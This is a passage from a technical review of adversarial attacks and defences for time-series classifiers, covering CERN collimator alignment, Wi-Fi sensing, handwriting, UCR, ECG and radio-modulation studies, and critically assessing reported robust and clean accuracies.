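Robust accuracy rose at all three budgets, and most at the largest. Clean accuracy did not fall, which is unusual for adversarial training. A gain of one window is too small to support Fink and colleagues' suggestion that the altered windows acted as useful extra data for a small training set. A safer conclusion is that fine-tuning did no measurable harm. The paper does not include a network trained for the same extra time on clean windows, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the attack.

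The researchers also remark that fine-tuning gave better robust and clean accuracy than full adversarial training from the start, but they give no figures and say that it was not part of the evaluation. They do not state the budget or length of the fine-tuning, so it cannot be reproduced exactly from the paper.

The results come from one network and one dataset, and the 296 test windows may contain less information than 296 independent windows would. The 1,689 windows in the dataset came from hundreds of scans, so some probably share a scan and its noise. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, studied a stronger form of this problem, in which test windows overlap. On two sets of body-movement recordings, using almost four times as many windows gave less than twice as much information. The gain of 55 windows at the largest budget is too big to dismiss on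 these grounds, but the smaller gains are less certain.

### Preprocessing and linked channels in other systems

Other studies also find that attacks look stronger when they are not constrained by how a system produces its inputs. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) attacked networks that recognise people's activities from how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. They used an L2 limit, which restricts the total energy of the alteration, so their budgets are not directly comparable with those at CERN. In the constrained version of the attack, they also smoothed the alteration over time and made it consistent across neighbouring frequencies and antennas, as a real radio disturbance would be.

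The constraints cut the attack's average success rate from 53.5% to 27.1% on one activity dataset and from 75.4% to 19.3% on another. But on one dataset for identifying people by their Wi-Fi signals, the success rate rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. Every alteration the constraints allow is also available to the unconstrained attack, so that attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Its low success rate is therefore only weak evidence that the identification networks are robust.

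Constraints offer less protection once the attacker knows about them. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) studied systems whose input features must obey known relationships. These relationships significantly hindered attacks that didn't account for them, but attacks could still succeed while satisfying them. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar pattern for images. Low-pass filters in front of a classifier greatly weakened several standard attacks, and the paper's solution for the attacker is to include the filter in the optimisation, much as the CERN attack includes normalisation.

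### Alterations that persist across windows

A single misclassified window may do little harm at CERN, because operators watch how the class probabilities develop during a scan and could dismiss a brief jump. A run of errors is more dangerous. Attacking each window separately cannot show whether such a run is possible, because neighbouring windows share all but one of their readings, and separate attacks would alter the same reading in different ways.

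Fink and colleagues define an adversarial sequence as a run of misclassified windows in which every shared reading has the same alteration. They call the sequence smooth if the class probabilities C change little from one altered window to the next:

$$\|C(\hat X_j) - C(\hat X_{j+1})\|_1 < \kappa$$

Here κ is a small constant. The attack has to work on the raw signal, because the same reading takes a slightly different normalised value in each window.

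The pooled-gradient attack in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* follows the same consistency rule. It chooses one alteration for each moment t from this sum:

$$g_t = \sum_{i\,:\,t \in \text{window } i} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_t}$$

With windows of 96 readings, up to 96 gradients contribute to each sum. On data from electricity transformers, the attack that uses these sums raised the mean squared error of four forecasting models by 10.9% on average. A similar attack with momentum but no summing raised it by 6.4%, and PGD raised it by 4.6%. These last two attacks treated each window separately, and the researchers then kept one of the conflicting alterations at random for each moment. This put both attacks at a disadvantage, which explains much of the gap.

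At CERN, Fink and colleagues optimised one alteration to cause as many errors as possible in windows 190 to 205 of a single scan that showed all three classes. The predictions for these windows changed smoothly from channelling to partial well, although the signals looked much the same. An operator could have missed the correct orientation. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept. They did not measure how often such sequences occur, or whether the fine-tuned network resists them.

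The optimisation also used the whole scan at once, including readings recorded after the first error. This is appropriate for finding the worst possible noise, but an intruder working in real time would have much less freedom. Once the earlier readings are fixed, the intruder can alter only two new values in each new window, one per channel. To prove that a run of errors must end at a given window, a verifier would have to show that no permitted choice of those two values causes another error, which is difficult because it again involves verifying the normalisation step. RWTH Aachen's *Paper at RExAI 2026* announces a follow-up by Fink, Fernandez Adiego and Katoen on verifying sliding-window classifiers against requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language that can express, for example, a limit on how long an error may last.

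## The character-trajectory benchmark of image defences

The handwriting benchmark in *Benchmarking Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Time-Series Data* is the most direct test of whether adversarial training transfers from images to signals. Siddiqui, Dengel and Ahmed (2020) trained networks on pen recordings using three defences that had withstood strong attacks on images, then attacked the networks in five ways.

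### The pen recordings

The recordings come from one person writing single letters on a graphics tablet, which measured the pen 200 times a second. *Character Trajectories* (Williams, 2006) describes 2,858 samples with three channels: horizontal movement, vertical movement and the force on the pen tip. The published values are rates of change, so the first two channels hold the pen's velocity. Williams also smoothed the samples and shifted each one to best match the average velocity profile. The dataset includes only letters written without lifting the pen, so it has 20 classes and omits f, i, j, k, t and x.

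Siddiqui and colleagues used 1,383 series for training, 606 for validation and 869 for testing. One person wrote all of them, so the test measures accuracy only on new samples of that person's writing. The task is also easy, as a network with ordinary training classified 98.16% of the test series correctly, which is closer to typical results on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

Each series in the benchmark has 206 time steps, but *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) lists original lengths of 109 to 205. For that archive, every recording was cut to 182 steps. Siddiqui and colleagues probably used padded series instead, in which case up to 97 of the 206 steps contain no handwriting. They mention no mask to protect the padding from attack, although *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* treats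 changes to padding as easily spotted artefacts. An attacker who can change the padding has more freedom than a real pen would allow, so the networks may look weaker than they are.

Padding can also change the size of the budget relative to the handwriting. Siddiqui and colleagues normalised the data to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, but do not say whether they did so per series, per channel or over the whole dataset. If they normalised each channel of each series after padding it with zeros, the zeros in the shortest recording would lower the standard deviation to 73% of its value for the handwriting alone. A budget of 0.3 would then equal 0.22 standard deviations of the handwriting.

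### What the budget allows a pen to do

The researchers trained the defended networks with a budget of 0.3 and attacked them at six budgets from 0.05 to 0.3. These budgets correspond to attacks from 26 dB, which is weaker than the usual attack on CIFAR-10, to 10.5 dB, which is considerably stronger.

An L-infinity limit on velocity has an unusual effect, because velocity errors add up as the pen moves. Suppose the pen swings from side to side once in 100 time steps, and its velocity follows a sine wave with standard deviation σ per step. The width of the swing is then

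$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\cdot 100\,\sigma}{\pi} \approx 45\sigma$$

An attacker who adds 0.3σ to the velocity at every step moves the pen's final position by 30σ, two-thirds of the width of the swing. Alternately adding and subtracting 0.3σ uses the same L-infinity budget but never moves the pen more than 0.3σ out of place.

A steady drift might turn one letter into another. The original label would then be wrong, and adversarial training would penalise the network for a reasonable answer. Adding up the altered velocities and redrawing the letters would show how often this happens, but Siddiqui and colleagues do not report doing this.

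Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, found that when a classifier uses pen positions, attacks borrowed from images often add visible jitter to the strokes, even if the norm of the change is small. Their attack instead inserts and deletes points along the stroke, which mostly preserves its shape. The 2020 benchmark does not test robustness to this kind of change.

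### The three defences

The first defence is standard adversarial training, in which the network trains only on PGD examples. The paper's formula defines the training label as the network's own prediction, which is probably a mistake. A network trained from scratch on its own predictions could not learn the letters, so training must have used the true labels at some point.

The second defence is TRADES, which adds a penalty for differences between the predictions on clean and altered series. The researchers tried seven values of the penalty weight, 1/λ, from 0.01 to 10.

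The third is feature denoising, which changes the network and can be combined with any training method. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, introduced it after looking at the features inside image networks. Small changes to the pixels grew as they passed through the layers, and features became active in parts of the image with no relevant content. The proposed remedy is a layer that averages similar features. Siddiqui and colleagues used a version called Gaussian non-local means and placed it before every pooling layer. For a time series, it replaces the features x_i at time step i with

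$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_k e^{\theta(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x_k)/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here θ and φ are learned transformations of the features, each with d = 64 outputs. The weights w_ij sum to one, and training determines which time steps get large weights. The average is "non-local" because it covers the whole series, not just neighbouring steps. In the letter m, for example, the layer could average the features of the two arches. Disturbances that differ between the arches would partly cancel, but an attacker could push both in the same direction. The layer is differentiable, so PGD can compute gradients through it and adapt to the averaging.

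### The five attacks

The benchmark combines two white-box attacks with three black-box attacks. All of them aim for any wrong label, not a particular one.

| Attack | Information used | Search |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | One step from each of 100 random starts |
| PGD | Gradients | 100 steps from each of 10 random starts |
| Random noise | Network outputs | Best of 100 random alterations |
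| SimBA | Class probabilities | Moves one value at a time by ε |
| Boundary attack | Predicted label only | Starts from a wrong label and moves towards the original |

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, the Simple Black-box Attack. In its simplest form, it picks a random pixel value, tries adding and then subtracting a fixed amount, and keeps a change that lowers the probability of the correct class. Image attackers have to limit their attempts because images contain so many values. A pen recording has only 206 × 3 = 618 values, so Siddiqui and colleagues let the attack try all of them, which takes at most 1,236 queries after the initial prediction.

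For a linear classifier, one full pass of this kind finds the worst change within the budget, because the best direction for each value does not depend on the others. In a neural network, later changes can make earlier ones less useful, and SimBA never goes back to revise them. SimBA is still a useful check because it needs no gradients, but some defences can hinder it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) point out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that many robust training methods make a network's output nearly flat around each sample, which also hampers attacks that, like SimBA, rely on class probabilities.

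The boundary attack is a much weaker check here. Brendel and colleagues designed it for models that output only a label. It moves towards the original input in random steps, rejecting any that restores the correct label, and minimises the L2 norm of the perturbation instead of the L-infinity norm.

The four-value classifier from earlier shows why this matters. Its weights are (0.6, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3), and its score for the example series is 0.3. The alteration with the smallest L2 norm that brings the score to zero is

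$$\delta = -\frac{0.3}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w = (-0.36,\; 0.12,\; -0.06,\; 0.18)$$

Its largest entry is 0.36, which exceeds a budget of 0.3. But moving every value by 0.25 in the harmful direction also brings the score to zero. Since the benchmark discards results that exceed the budget, a perfect boundary attack would fail at 0.3 even though adversarial examples exist within that budget.

The researchers also show one recording on which all five attacks fooled the undefended network at a budget of 0.3. Each attack changed the prediction to the same wrong letter, which they take as a sign that the network represents the two letters similarly. Since random noise was enough to change the prediction, the recording probably lay close to the network's boundary between the two letters.

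### Robust and clean accuracy

The undefended network's accuracy fell almost to 0% under the strongest attack. Adversarial training and TRADES made networks much more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. The paper gives robust accuracy only as curves, so the exact gain at each budget is unknown.

The clean accuracies do appear as numbers.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with denoising |
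|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.16% | 97.35% |
| Adversarial training | 95.40% | 94.71% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 0.01 | 95.63% | 97.93% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 0.05 | 97.47% | 98.39% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 0.1 | 97.70% | 97.81% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 0.5 | 95.86% | 90.10% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 95.05% | 95.05% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 5 | 90.10% | – |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 10 | 88.61% | 87.46% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, and TRADES with a weight of 1 lowered it by 3.1. These losses are small for protection against so large a perturbation budget, but the number of errors more than doubled, from 16 of the 869 test series with the ordinary network to 40 with adversarial training and 43 with TRADES.

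Heavier TRADES penalties reduced accuracy further. At a weight of 10, the network made 99 errors, and its clean accuracy on the training set was only 93.0%, compared with 98.8% at a weight of 1. The penalty seems to have stopped the network from fitting some of the letters at all, since overfitting cannot explain lower accuracy on the training data.

Siddiqui and colleagues report that heavier TRADES penalties also made the networks more robust. However, a series that the network misclassifies without an attack cannot count as robust, so a network with a penalty weight of 10 cannot exceed 88.61% robust accuracy at any attack budget. A network with a weight of 1 does at least as well as that network at any budget where the attack lowers its accuracy by no more than 6.4 points. Siddiqui and colleagues chose the weight of 1 for their best TRADES model.

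Increasing the penalty lowers clean accuracy more on some image datasets than on others. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points on MNIST. The same increase lowered it by 7.6 points on the pen data, even though that data is nearly as easy to classify as MNIST without an attack. However, the relative perturbation budgets differ.

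The results at low weights suggest that individual figures are noisy. A weight of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the ordinary loss, so the network should score close to 98.16%, but it scored 95.63%, lower than the networks with weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The paper reports one figure for each setting and no repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may reflect chance in training more than the choice of method.

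### Why denoising gave mixed results

Adding the denoising layer to adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.40% to 94.71% and slightly reduced robustness. Adding the layer to TRADES with a weight of 1 improved robustness and left clean accuracy unchanged.

Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the lower robustness under adversarial training mainly to the loss of clean accuracy, since every clean error also lowers robust accuracy. They argue that this loss is acceptable on ImageNet, where they put accuracy after adversarial training at only 35%, but harmful on time series, where accuracy starts high.

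The ImageNet results contradict this explanation. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, denoising raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 62.32% to 65.30%. The starting accuracy is also irrelevant, because six extra errors in 869 series lower accuracy by 0.7 points whether the network began at 95% or 35%.

Chance is a simpler explanation. For a network with 95% accuracy, the standard error on 869 test series is about 0.7 points, as large as the difference itself. Denoising also had no consistent effect on TRADES, raising clean accuracy by 2.3 points at a weight of 0.01 and lowering it by 5.8 at a weight of 0.5. The network with the 5.8-point drop reached only 89.1% accuracy on its training data, so its training had probably gone wrong.

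Siddiqui and colleagues report that networks with denoising often did not converge when the TRADES weight was above 1, and the table has no result for a weight of 5. The design of the denoising layer may be responsible. In the image version, a small convolution processes the averaged features, and a shortcut adds them back to the originals, so the network can keep details that averaging would remove. When Xie and colleagues removed the shortcut, the training loss stopped falling. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the weighted average but mention neither the convolution nor the shortcut. If they left out the shortcut, that could explain why the networks did not converge.

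Denoising may not do much for images either. Xie and colleagues found that it raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000 steps of PGD. But their attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class out of 1,000, which is much harder than producing any wrong class. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) retested the method with untargeted attacks on 1,000 images. At a budget of 16/255, the original networks scored 7.5% with denoising and 6.3% without. At 4/255, newly trained networks scored 38.9% with denoising and 39.7% without. Both differences could be due to chance. The handwriting benchmark also used untargeted attacks, so its small and inconsistent effects are closer to the image results than the benchmark paper's explanation suggests.

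### The claim of "similar robustness"

Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the image defences provide "similar robustness" on time series. They did not train or attack any image networks, so the comparison rests on published results, which vary too much for "similar" to have a clear meaning. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, kept about twice as much accuracy under attack as their CIFAR-10 network. Without exact robust accuracies for the pen data, readers cannot tell which of these two the pen-data results resemble.

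The evidence also covers only one dataset. The researchers say they found consistent results on several others but had no space to show them. They do not describe the network's layers or the length of training, which makes the study hard to repeat. They also do not compare different kinds of network. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* makes this criticism of earlier research in general, saying it focused on attacks and defences rather than on the models.

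The benchmark does support the narrower claim that, on recordings of one person's handwriting, PGD-based training greatly improved robustness to perturbations of up to 0.3 standard deviations, while lowering clean accuracy by about 3 points. The defended networks withstood a PGD attack with many steps and restarts, and also SimBA, which needs no gradients. Gradient masking is therefore less likely to explain the whole gain, although it could have weakened both attacks. The researchers used the standard image methods, and their only change for signals was to remove the limit on the range of values.

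## Results on the UCR archive and on heart, radio and body-sensor signals

The handwriting benchmark covers one dataset from one writer, but researchers have also tried PGD training on the whole UCR archive and on heart, radio and brain signals. Accuracy under attack rose in almost every case, though the gains and the loss of clean accuracy varied widely. Some of the attacks used for testing were too weak to support the reported figures.

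### The UCR archive

*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* has the broadest coverage. Han trained InceptionTime on all 128 datasets, and ResNet18 on a subset with two datasets from each of the archive's categories. Adversarial training combined the original series with examples from a 40-step PGD attack. Han then ran six white-box attacks with a budget of 0.1, including GM, which makes smooth changes, and C&W, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The last row of the table shows training time as a multiple of ordinary training.

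| Test | InceptionTime, ordinary | InceptionTime, PGD-trained | InceptionTime, ensemble | ResNet18, ordinary | ResNet18, PGD-trained | ResNet18, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.3% | 80.7% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| FGSM | 48.6% | 57.9% | 62.9% | 50.0% | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 57.7% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.5% | 64.3% | 66.8% |
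| GM | 47.8% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| SWAP | 46.3% | 50.9% | 58.1% | 59.2% | 73.6% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 44.6% | 52.0% | 57.2% | 48.9% | 63.8% | 66.3% |
| Training time | 1 | 22 | 6.5 | 1 | 38 | 6.1 |

Adversarial training raised InceptionTime's accuracy under PGD by 10.1 percentage points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.6. For ResNet18, the gain was 14.8 points and the loss was 0.7. InceptionTime's gain is smaller, at 7.2 points, if we judge each network by the attack that lowered its accuracy most, which was PGD for the ordinary network (43.7%) and SWAP for the PGD-trained one (50.9%).

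The ordinary InceptionTime kept 43.7% accuracy after 1,000 steps of PGD. In the earlier study by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, BIM left a ResNet with 27.3% on the 85 older datasets at the same budget. Some of the difference probably comes from newer, unnormalised datasets, where a change of 0.1 can be negligible. Such datasets also reduce the measured benefit of adversarial training, because the attack does little harm on them even without it.

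The training attack may have been too weak as well. Han gives a step size of 0.0005 for the test attacks, enough to cover the budget several times in 1,000 steps, but gives no separate step size for training. If the 40 training steps were the same size, they could move a value by only 0.02, or 0.021 with the small random start. The network would then have trained on perturbations only about a fifth as large as the test budget allowed, and its results would understate what PGD training can do. Han has released the code, so other researchers can check this setting.

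### An ensemble of randomly augmented networks

Han proposes a defence that needs less computation, shown in the "ensemble" columns. It trains six copies of the network separately and averages their outputs. One copy receives the series unchanged. The other five each receive it with a different change: random noise on some values, Gaussian noise on all values, scattered values set to zero, short segments set to zero, or smoothing. The ensemble also applies these changes during classification, so the outputs of most of the copies vary slightly each time they process the same series.

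The ensemble beat PGD training in 11 of the 12 comparisons and took 29% as long to train with InceptionTime and 16% as long with ResNet18. However, much of the advantage comes from better clean accuracy. The PGD attack lowered the InceptionTime ensemble's accuracy by 28.0 points and the PGD-trained network's by 26.9. With ResNet18, the drops were 18.8 and 15.7 points. Averaging several networks usually improves accuracy even without augmentation, but Han doesn't report results for an ensemble of six ordinary or six PGD-trained networks.

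Han also does not describe any attack adapted to the randomness. The paper's theoretical argument for the defence assumes that the attacker computes a gradient under one random change and the network then classifies under another, so the gradient does not match the change used for classification. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random changes. Croce and Hein did this and measured lower accuracy than published for every randomised image defence they tested.

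The attack's very small steps may already do some of this averaging. Suppose the random changes leave each step with a 58% chance of moving a value in the right direction. After 1,000 steps of 0.0005, the value will have moved an average of 0.08 in that direction, most of the way to the limit of 0.1. Adapting the attack might therefore lower the ensemble's accuracy by less than it did for the image defences, but how much less would have to be tested.

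The ensemble's 2.1-point lead over PGD training under the PGD attack with InceptionTime is also too small to rely on. BIM and PGD differ in this study only by a random start of at most 0.001, yet the PGD-trained network scored 57.7% under BIM and 53.8% under PGD. The listed settings do not explain a gap of that size, and the ensemble was 3.4 points behind under BIM. The results support the ensemble as a way to gain some robustness and clean accuracy with little computation, but do not establish that it is more robust than PGD training.

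In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) instead pursue certified robustness, a guarantee that no alteration up to a certain size can change the prediction.

### Heartbeats and 12-lead recordings

Ma and Liang tested PGD training on ECG signals in three papers. The first, *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification* (2020), used the MIT-BIH dataset, which contains about 109,000 single heartbeats in five classes. These heartbeats come from 47 people, so the test set probably includes people who are also in the training set. The second paper used CPSC2018, whose 12-lead recordings fall into nine classes, and the third used both datasets.

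They chose the largest budgets at which they could still read the signals by eye, 0.1 for the heartbeats and 0.01 for the 12-lead recordings. Both budgets are relative to the signal's peak, which is 1, rather than its standard deviation. A heart trace stays near its baseline most of the time, so its standard deviation is well below its peak. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the budgets would correspond to signal-to-perturbation ratios of 6 dB and 26 dB.

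The table shows results from Ma and Liang's third paper under 100 steps of PGD. They trained an eight-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no convolutions, and a 30-layer convolutional network (CNN) on the heartbeats. The Jacobian penalty, a defence from image research, discourages the network's outputs from changing quickly with its inputs. The last row shows Ma and Liang's own method.

| Training | MLP, clean | MLP, budget 0.1 | CNN, clean | CNN, budget 0.1 | 12-lead CNN, clean | 12-lead CNN, budget 0.01 |
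|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 0.4% |
| PGD | 90.9% | 57.1% | 91.2% | 64.7% | 82.7% | 63.6% |
| Jacobian penalty | 87.2% | 38.5% | 88.5% | 50.1% | 82.2% | 67.3% |
| Noise-to-signal penalty | 90.0% | 73.4% | 93.3% | 72.4% | 83.3% | 67.3% |

The attack reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy to almost zero, and PGD training raised accuracy under attack to between 57% and 65%. On heartbeats, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points for the MLP and 2.7 points for the CNN.

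On the 12-lead data, clean accuracy rose by 3.1 points, or 14 of 450 test recordings. Ma and Liang suggest that the adversarial examples served as extra training data for a small dataset. That is plausible, but the gain is small, and the two penalties raised clean accuracy by similar amounts without adding examples. The ordinary network may have come from a poor training run.

PGD training also helped against large random noise on the heartbeats. With noise of up to 0.3, the ordinary CNN scored 74.3% and the PGD-trained one 89.2%. But on the 12-lead data, the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks fell sharply as the noise grew.

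### The noise-to-signal penalty

Ma and Liang's method penalises a network's sensitivity directly, without running an attack during training. It relies on the fact that a network built from ReLU units is exactly linear in a small region around each input. In that region, the logit of the true class is z_y = w_y·x + b_y, where the weights w_y depend on the region. An alteration δ changes the logit by w_y·δ, so its effect relative to the logit has an upper bound:

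$$\frac{|w_y\cdot\delta|}{|z_y|} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon\,\|w_y\|_1}{|z_y|} \;=\; R$$

For the four-value classifier used earlier, the absolute weights add up to 1.2 and the score is 0.3. With a budget of 0.1, R is 0.4. R reaches 1 at a budget of 0.25, the smallest at which an attacker can change the label. Training adds β·log(1 + R) to the loss, where ε is set to 1 and β sets the penalty's strength. Shrinking the network's weights or increasing the true class's logit can reduce the penalty.

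To first order, PGD training has a similar effect, since it penalises the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient. The new penalty uses the gradient of the logit, divided by the logit. The penalty saved little time because training with it requires differentiating a gradient. The heartbeat CNN took 8.9 hours to train with the penalty and 9.2 hours with ten-step PGD.

The bound on R does not prove robustness, because it holds only while the alteration is too small to switch any ReLU unit on or off, and it covers only the true class. An attacker can also raise the logit of a wrong class.

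Under PGD, the penalty beat adversarial training by 16.4 points with the MLP and 7.6 with the CNN. The 3.8-point lead on the 12-lead data amounts to 17 recordings, too few to be sure of. The method also uses a squared-error loss and a margin loss, but these do not explain its results. In Ma and Liang's first paper, a CNN trained with only those two losses scored 3% at a budget of 0.1, compared with 71% when they added the penalty.

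Either the method is very sensitive to β or its results vary a lot between training runs. On the validation heartbeats, the CNN scored 73.7% under attack with β = 0.3 and 53.0% with β = 0.4. Four of the eight settings from 0.1 to 0.8 beat the best PGD-trained network.

### Other attacks on the heart-trace networks

In their first paper, Ma and Liang also used SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs on thousands of random variations of the input. It is slow, so they ran it on only 162 heartbeats from each class. The table compares SPSA with PGD at a budget of 0.1.

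| Network and training | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, PGD training | 57% | 58% |
| MLP, noise-to-signal penalty | 61% | 51% |
| CNN, PGD training | 65% | 66% |
| CNN, noise-to-signal penalty | 71% | 58% |

PGD and SPSA give nearly the same accuracy on the PGD-trained networks. On the networks trained with the penalty, SPSA lowered accuracy by 10 and 13 points more than PGD did, even though it uses less information. This is a typical sign of gradient masking. Sampling error on 810 heartbeats is less than 2 points, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

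Ma and Liang interpret the SPSA results as evidence against gradient masking because the penalty still did best overall. The penalty kept more accuracy than PGD training at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, but PGD training kept more on both networks at 0.1, the budget they consider the limit of a readable signal. Their third paper used different values of β and did not repeat the SPSA test, so the penalty's larger leads under PGD attack may not hold against other attacks.

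PGD also overestimated the robustness of some PGD-trained networks. The third paper tested SAP, an attack designed to make smooth changes to heart traces. At a nominal budget of 0.1, the PGD-trained MLP scored 24.5% under SAP, compared with 57.1% under PGD. If SAP's changes stayed within the same L-infinity limit, PGD missed many adversarial examples. The PGD-trained CNN scored higher under both attacks, with 73.8% under SAP and 64.7% under PGD. Its robustness to PGD, SPSA and SAP makes it the best-supported positive result on heart traces.

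### Choosing the training budget

Ma and Liang also trained networks with several perturbation budgets. The table, from their third paper, shows the accuracy of their 12-lead networks under 100 steps of PGD.

| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 0.01 | Attack at 0.05 | Attack at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 83.8% | 50.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 82.7% | 63.6% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 73.1% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 19.3% |
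| 0.1 | 62.9% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 32.0% |

Training at half the test budget lowered accuracy by 13 points under an attack at 0.01, so the drop on the UCR archive could be considerable if Han's training attack reached only a fifth of its budget. Training at a much larger budget than necessary also did harm because it lowered clean accuracy, which limits accuracy under attack. Some of these figures may still be too high, since the network trained at 0.05 scored only 34.2% under SAP at 0.01.

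Adversarial training with large budgets failed on heartbeat signals. The CNN trained with a budget of 0.3 kept 93.2% clean accuracy but scored 13.5% under an attack at 0.1, compared with 64.7% for the CNN trained at 0.1. In Ma and Liang's first paper, a CNN trained at 0.3 scored 52% under a 20-step attack at the same budget and 0% under a 100-step attack. Training had made it resistant to short attacks like those used in training, much as happens to image networks after catastrophic overfitting.

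The step size may be the cause. Ma and Liang state a default of 0.01, so ten training steps can move a value by at most 0.1, a third of the distance to the limit.

### Radio signals

Maroto and colleagues applied adversarial training to modulation recognition in *SafeAMC*. Their main dataset, RML2018.01a, has more than 2.5 million signals of 1,024 time steps in 24 classes. In the noisiest signals, the background noise has 100 times the power of the transmission, which limits accuracy even without an attack. They compared a small convolutional network, VT_CNN2_BF, with a ResNet. The table shows accuracy for two strengths of training attack, where a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

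| Network and training | Clean | Attack at 25 dB | Attack at 20 dB | Attack at 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Small network, PGD at 20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| Small network, PGD at 15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet, PGD at 20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
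| ResNet, PGD at 15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

At 20 dB, the attack reduced the small network's accuracy almost to the 4.2% expected from random guessing. Adversarial training at 20 dB raised its accuracy under attack to 25.1% but lowered its clean accuracy by 8.0 points. The ResNet gained 14.8 points under attack but lost 24.7 points on clean signals, about three times the small network's loss.

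Training with the stronger attack helped the small network at every attack strength tested, but did not help the ResNet at any of them. Maroto and colleagues suggest that the ResNet overfitted the training set because it is the more complex model. They do not report accuracy on the training signals, which would help to check this explanation.

The table points to a more direct limit, since robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The ResNet trained at 15 dB had a clean accuracy of 31.2%, below the 32.5% that the ResNet trained at 20 dB achieved under attack. The small network trained at 20 dB had a 12-point gap between its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack, which left more room for stronger training to help.

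The researchers also tested an attacker who alters the signal before it reaches the receiver, so the channel adds further noise to the altered signal. This weakened the 20 dB attack on the ordinary ResNet, whose accuracy rose from 17.7% to 25.1%. The accuracy of the version trained at 20 dB hardly changed, rising from 32.5% to 32.8%.

### Why two modulations became indistinguishable

As described earlier, adversarial training left one network unable to tell QAM16 from QAM64. This happened in a smaller experiment on an older dataset with 11 classes. QAM16 places its points on a 4 × 4 grid and QAM64 on an 8 × 8 grid. If both signals have an average power of 1, the possible coordinates are:

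- QAM16: ±0.32 and ±0.95
- QAM64: ±0.15, ±0.46, ±0.77 and ±1.08

Turning QAM64 into QAM16 requires moving each coordinate by 0.13 to 0.18. A perturbation 20 dB below the signal has a power of 0.01, which allows a shift of about 0.07 in each coordinate, roughly half the distance needed. The attacker can therefore move many points about midway between their QAM64 and QAM16 positions, and background noise then hides the remaining difference.

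Adversarial training keeps the original label and penalises the network for being uncertain. Maroto and colleagues propose setting the perturbation budget according to the modulation and its closest alternatives, so QAM64 would get a smaller budget than a modulation with widely spaced constellation points.

### Comparison with maximum-likelihood classification

Radio signals offer a check that photographs do not, because there is a formula for the best possible classifier. If the receiver knows the channel and its noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate, the likelihood of receiving the points r₁, …, r_T under a modulation M with states s_j is

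$$p(r\,|\,M) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j=1}^{|M|} \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|r_t-s_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The maximum-likelihood method picks the modulation with the highest likelihood given the received signal. To fool it, an attacker should move each received point towards the nearest state of the target modulation. Maroto and colleagues tested whether attacks on neural networks also move points this way. They trained the small network on simulated signals and used FGSM to push two examples towards BPSK, which has only two states.

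The points moved in seemingly random directions with ordinary training, but visibly towards the BPSK states with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network therefore seems to rely more on the positions of the points, as the optimal method does. This evidence comes from plots of two signals, and the match was incomplete because the points moved closer together in only one of the two coordinates.

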